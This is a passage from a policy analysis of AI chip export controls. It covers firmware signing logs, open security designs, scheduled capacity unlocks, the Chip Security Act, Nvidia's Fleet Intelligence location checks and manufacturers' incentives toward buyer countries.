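Proving that one version is in a log of a million versions takes 640 bytes. The log's software combines the digests in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one digest represents the whole list. A million versions need 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and the manufacturer supplies one 32-byte digest for each round. B could carry this proof to the chip with the firmware, without a network connection.

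A log would stop the manufacturer from secretly making a special version for B's chips, or a permissive one for a favoured customer. A thief with a stolen key would have to publish the forged firmware before any chip would run it. Current attestation lets an outsider learn that a chip matches a version Nvidia recognises, but not what else Nvidia has signed.

The manufacturer could still sign any firmware it liked. The log would record a version with stricter limits but wouldn't stop chips from running it. A firmware file's digest also doesn't show what the firmware does, so reviewers would need the source code and a way to confirm that it produces the same file. A dishonest log operator could show different lists to different parties, so several independent parties would have to compare copies.

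Even so, a log would help B by making an otherwise hidden breach public, perhaps before the new firmware reached any of B's chips.

#### Open designs

Two projects publish designs for the part of a chip that checks firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched Caliptra in 2022 as a block that companies can build into their own processors. Google announced OpenTitan in 2019, and the non-profit company lowRISC manages it. OpenTitan includes a design for a complete security chip.

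With an open design, outsiders can read the code that checks signatures and look for a hidden second key. Nvidia's security system for the H100 is much harder to examine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes it as proprietary and highly complex, and researchers had to piece together how it works.

Even with an open design such as Caliptra, the manufacturer puts its own public key in the finished chip and holds the signing key, so it can still sign new firmware. The firmware that Caliptra accepts may also be secret, and the factory could build something different from the published design. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the rule-checking hardware in a separate block, so that the manufacturer can publish that block's design without revealing the rest of the chip.

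Open designs are most useful when combined with the other remedies. The companies behind Caliptra, for example, have already designed one form of two-signature check, which can require the owner's signature as well as the manufacturer's.

#### Keys held by the owner

PC owners often have some control over the keys on their machines. Dell, for example, lets expert users overwrite the active list of trusted signers from the firmware menu. Owner control makes sense there because Secure Boot protects the owner from attackers. A scheduled unlock has to restrain the owner, and if B held the root key, it could use it on the first day to sign firmware with no speed limit. Giving B a key that could only refuse updates would avoid this, but B could use it to block repairs.

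The chip could also transfer the root key's powers to B when the schedule ends. Its read-only code would trust the manufacturer's key until the final unlock burned a fuse, and would then trust B's key instead. The manufacturer would lose control of the firmware only in 2030. B could then sign its own firmware fixes, and would no longer have to worry about the manufacturer's key being stolen or the manufacturer dropping the product.

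OpenTitan already separates the chip's maker from its owner, who can sign the software that runs after the first boot stage. But the right to sign firmware is only useful to someone who can write it. To write firmware for a chip like the H100, B would need source code and technical documents that Nvidia keeps private.

#### Firmware frozen at sale

The most drastic remedy is to make the chips reject all new firmware from the day of sale. The manufacturer could no longer replace the regulator or the schedule, even under orders from its own government, and a stolen key would be useless against these chips. The manufacturer would still control any replacement chips, and any backdoor it had hidden in the original chips before the sale would remain.

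Faults in the lock would also become permanent. Much of an H100's firmware comes with the driver, so a complete freeze would tie B to the driver version current at the time of sale, and new AI software might stop supporting that version within a few years.

A narrower freeze, like the permanent bottom layer considered for flexHEG, would cover only the date check and the speed limit. Later updates could still slow the chip in other ways, such as by adding a new temperature limit. Requiring a second signature on those updates would make it much harder to slow the chip deliberately. The second signer would need engineers who could tell a genuine temperature limit from a false one.

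## Nvidia, Washington and Beijing on who may switch chips off

A manufacturer that holds the root key can cancel a scheduled unlock or bring it forward, so country B needs to know what the manufacturer wants and whose orders it follows. Nvidia had to answer both questions publicly in 2025 and 2026. It told Chinese regulators that nobody could switch off its chips remotely, while the US Congress considered a bill to make exported chips easier to trace.

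### China's complaint about the H20

The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed so that it could keep selling in China under US export rules. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, gives an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful. The US government blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and told Nvidia in July that it would allow them again.

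On 31 July, about two weeks after that news, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, meaning hidden features that would let an outsider track the chip or shut it down. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips, and American experts who had supposedly said the technology for locating and disabling Nvidia's chips was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had any such feature.

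Nvidia denied it, and in early August published a longer statement saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It argued that such features would give hackers a way in. It also rejected a comparison with phones that can be wiped remotely, because a phone's owner chooses that feature and controls it.

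A scheduled unlock would avoid part of this objection, because both sides would know about the limit before the sale and the chip would need no remote control. But the warning about hackers would still apply to the signing keys. Nvidia's denial covered only its chips as they stood in August 2025, not the firmware it might sign in 2027, and new firmware is the most likely way for a restriction to reach chips already in China.

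The denial did not restore sales. Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Tang and Tran cite reports that China was approving imports of the more powerful H200 selectively after the United States opened the way for them. In some cases, buyers also had to purchase a minimum quantity of Chinese chips under a "70:30" ratio.

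Fear of back doors probably explains only part of this. A rule that makes companies buy Chinese chips alongside American ones helps Chinese chip makers but doesn't protect against a hidden switch in the American ones. The complaint about the H20 may have been partly a pretext for a policy the Chinese government already wanted. But Nvidia had no quick way to disprove it, since outsiders can't easily confirm that a finished chip has no hidden features.

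### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether anyone had illegally diverted the chip.

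The broad definition of a mechanism covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and Commerce would choose among them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, lists data centre inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips. The signals are the toughest option, because each chip would have to report its location when it came online. Commerce could settle for periodic inspections and leave the chips unchanged. Rehman, who writes as a lay reader of the bill, objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first.

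In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, recalled in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this".

Foster said they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. He also has an interest in the bill's success. But his account became more believable at the end of November, when Nvidia announced that it would require some customers to use its location software. The association could still have a point about the wider industry, because other chip makers may be less prepared than Nvidia, and a location check can be feasible without being reliable.

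By December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Congressional leaders agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to it. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

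*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval the leaders needed and that they expected to publish the text within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it, and the president would have to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the text. China's government had already denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

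One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If it became law in December 2026, the ban would last until at least June 2028. The bill sets the earliest date sales could resume, unlike a scheduled unlock, which sets a deadline for ending a restriction.

The Chip Security Act mainly requires the detection of diverted chips and doesn't call for an off-switch, but Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. That bill would make fail-closed operating licences a requirement under US law for advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip could connect. Chinese regulators worried in 2025 that tracking would lead to remote control, and they can now point to a congressman's plan to do this.

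### What location software can find out

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate, the company said that "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it. Bloomberg described the November announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

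The software is free and open source. It shows an operator where its chips are, monitors their health and uses cryptography to check their integrity, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is about twice as many as a middle-tier country could have imported under the basic cap in the 2025 export timetable. The software's records help the Commerce Department audit exports, according to *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026).

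Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from server data and message travel times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Travel time limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. In the simplest check, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce, which the chip signs and returns. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 400 kilometres, so the chip is within 200 kilometres of the landmark.

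The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 38 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore, which is too slow for a chip in a Singapore data centre. To fake that location, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another device near the landmark.

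Real networks add delays that blur the result. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a best-case accuracy of about 20 miles. A signal travels 20 miles and back through fibre in about 0.3 milliseconds, so even a small unexplained delay matters. Tang and Tran report that early prototypes were accurate only to a few hundred miles. With that accuracy, a data centre in Hanoi, about 100 miles from the Chinese border, could look the same as one in southern China.

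Fleet Intelligence can't disable a chip. Nvidia has said that it is not a kill switch, according to Tang and Tran. They add that in February 2026 the location feature seemed to work only on Blackwell-class chips. The tool also can't report on a machine whose owner never runs it. Nvidia can require customers it knows about to use the tool, but a smuggler has no reason to comply. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but did not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. The company gave no start date for the new requirement.

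| Measure | What it requires | Can it stop a chip? | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | Some cloud companies must run software that reports on their chips | No | The chip keeps working |
| Chip Security Act, March 2026 text | Exported chips need a way to reveal diversion, which may be an inspection | The main requirement does not call for it | The chip keeps working |
| Foster's planned bill | A chip needs a licence before it can connect | Yes | An unlicensed chip stays off the network |
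| Scheduled unlock | The chip raises its own limit on a set date | No, though it is limited until then | The chip gains capacity |

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the fullest assessment of location checks, *Tracking AI Chips*, in September 2026. *Tracking AI Chips* compares methods on how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It favours a central system of timed signals, backed up by physical inspections of suspicious cases. The signals are cheaper than inspections and work better as the number of chips grows. Inventory software, video inspections and posting chips back for examination all did worse.

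CSET concluded that such a system would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a feasible but "non-trivial" cost. But it also found significant shortcomings, which it thought had received too little attention. It suggested letting companies try several methods before the government chose one.

Those findings support using location checks to decide where inspectors should look, but the checks are a poor basis for deciding whether a chip may run. If 50,000 chips were each checked once a day and one check in a thousand gave a false alarm, inspectors would have 50 false alarms to investigate every day. An automatic lock would instead wrongly stop 50 chips a day.

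Country A might want to allow the unlock only for chips that prove they are still in country B. That would be a reasonable defence against smuggling, but it would bring back the discretion that the schedule was meant to remove. Whoever ran the landmark servers used to check location could delay the unlock by shutting one down or disputing a measurement. B would be safer if the location checks continued but the chips unlocked whatever the result. A could still stop selling new chips if some of the old ones went missing.

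### A chip maker as judge of its customers

CSET also recommended that a trusted third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Petrie argued in 2024 that chip makers have a similar conflict, since they dislike refusing customers, and so should not decide who gets operating licences. Owners would instead apply directly to the regulator. Petrie also wanted auditors and security testers independent of the manufacturer to examine the design, since the manufacturer would prefer a cheap system that disturbed its customers as little as possible.

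Huang's testimony on 3 December gave an example of a seller judging its own customer. According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), he accepted that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them. The senators were particularly interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025 after inspections in which, Huang said, Megaspeed seemed reluctant to let Nvidia look at some of the boxes.

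Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading the public about diversion, and he replied that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. Even if Nvidia acted in good faith, a seller's belief is a weak safeguard, because the seller has a financial incentive to trust the buyer. In his opening statement, Scott asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted with such technology without permanent oversight (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

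This conflict of interest worries A more than B, because a manufacturer that wants to please its customers might unlock B's chips early, or be slow to fix a fault that let B do so. The conflict helps B, whose main worry is delay.

The third party CSET has in mind wouldn't settle the matter for B, because the Commerce Department would certify it. That makes sense for enforcing US export rules, but in a deal between rivals, B would see an organisation that needed A's approval to stay in business.

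### Would a chip maker keep its promise?

Nvidia has strong commercial reasons to be a reliable supplier to China. Tang and Tran report an estimate that the H200 policy would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million of the chips, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. If Nvidia hoped for orders on that scale, it wouldn't want a reputation for failing to unlock chips on schedule, and its customers in other countries would notice such failures too.

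How far this protects B depends on what else the manufacturer is allowed to sell there. If A bans new sales, the manufacturer has no more business in B to lose. If A allows them, the unlock competes with the manufacturer's newer products. Suppose B owns 50,000 chips that run at half speed. Unlocking them adds as much capacity as buying 25,000 full-speed chips of the same model, and the manufacturer earns nothing from it.

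B could change this by holding back part of the price. At an invented price of $30,000 each, 50,000 chips would cost $1.5 billion. B could pay 80 per cent on delivery and leave the other $300 million with a neutral bank until the final unlock, so the manufacturer would lose money if the unlock failed. A's government could also wait until the chips unlocked to collect a fee like the 25 per cent on H200 sales to China, so a delay would cost it money too.

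The arrangement would have to prevent B from keeping the $300 million by claiming the unlock had failed. A signed attestation report could show the bank that the chips had reached full capacity. The bank would need to trust the chips' attestation keys, which the manufacturer installs, so B might also want inspectors to test a sample of chips.

The manufacturer would also have a financial reason to lobby for B. Nvidia has lobbied with some success. Newsday linked the H200 approval to Huang's growing power and close relationship with the president. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026), Warren questioned whether Huang had been lobbying senators to kill the chip bills.

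But influence of this kind can fade quickly. By December 2026 Huang was telling senators that he had only recently understood Nvidia's place in geopolitics. In its November announcement, the company said it trusted Congress and the administration to decide which chips could go to "countries of concern", and how many, and to adapt those limits as technology advanced. This is a sensible position for an American company under investigation. For B, it means the manufacturer has publicly agreed that limits may change after the sale. Nvidia is also recruiting a chief compliance officer and a vice president for intelligence and national security, whose work will include the US government's concerns.

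An order from the home government would probably outweigh any commercial interest. When the Commerce Department required export licences for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion in one quarter on inventory and purchase commitments, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). That is about 18 times the $300 million that B held back in the example. There is no public record of the US government ordering Nvidia to sign firmware that restricts chips already sold, and such an order might face a legal challenge. But if Nvidia accepts losses of that size to obey export rules, it is unlikely to defy its government over one customer's unlock date. Officials can also influence the company without an order. Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports about a personal relationship that raised security concerns,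 and Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later, after senior US officials gave it their views.

A chip maker therefore protects B best against carelessness and delay, which a profitable contract can discourage. It offers little protection against a deliberate decision by A as long as it can still change the firmware. Commercial interest is also a stronger safeguard if the manufacturer is based in a neutral country, but the leading AI chips come from American companies.

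### Buyers that would rather make their own

China's response to the H20 suggests that B might refuse a scheduled unlock altogether. B's own chips might be slower, but no foreign company would control their firmware. Tang and Tran argue that tighter conditions on foreign chips increase a country's counterintelligence worries and give it a reason to rely on domestic computing. Each new layer of monitoring may also shorten how long American companies have influence over China's AI industry. If A adds a lock to make its exports safer, B could therefore stop buying them sooner.

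Timing makes the problem worse. Tang and Tran think China may use the H200 as a stopgap while its own factories expand. A country with that plan needs foreign capacity most in the first few years, but a scheduled unlock gives it the least then and the most at the end, when its own chips should be better and more plentiful. In the three-year example with firmware licences, B's chips could do only a quarter of their full work in 2027.

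A could unlock more at the start, for example 60 per cent of capacity in the first year, and then rise to 100 per cent in smaller steps. That would make the chips more attractive to a country building its own industry, but A would give up more of its lead when the lead mattered most. A would also have less left to offer in return for later inspections.

If B's own chips could replace most of the locked capacity by 2030, A would gain little by breaking its promise, so the promise would be more believable. B would also have less need for the last increase, and so less reason to keep admitting inspectors. The inspectors would also need access to the data centres that held B's own chips, or they would see a shrinking share of B's computing capacity.

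Few countries could replace American AI chips with their own. China has several companies that design such chips and factories that can make them, although they cannot yet produce enough to meet demand. Brazil or Malaysia could not build such an industry in the three years before a typical unlock. They could buy Chinese chips instead of American ones, but a Chinese manufacturer, also subject to its government, would then control the firmware.
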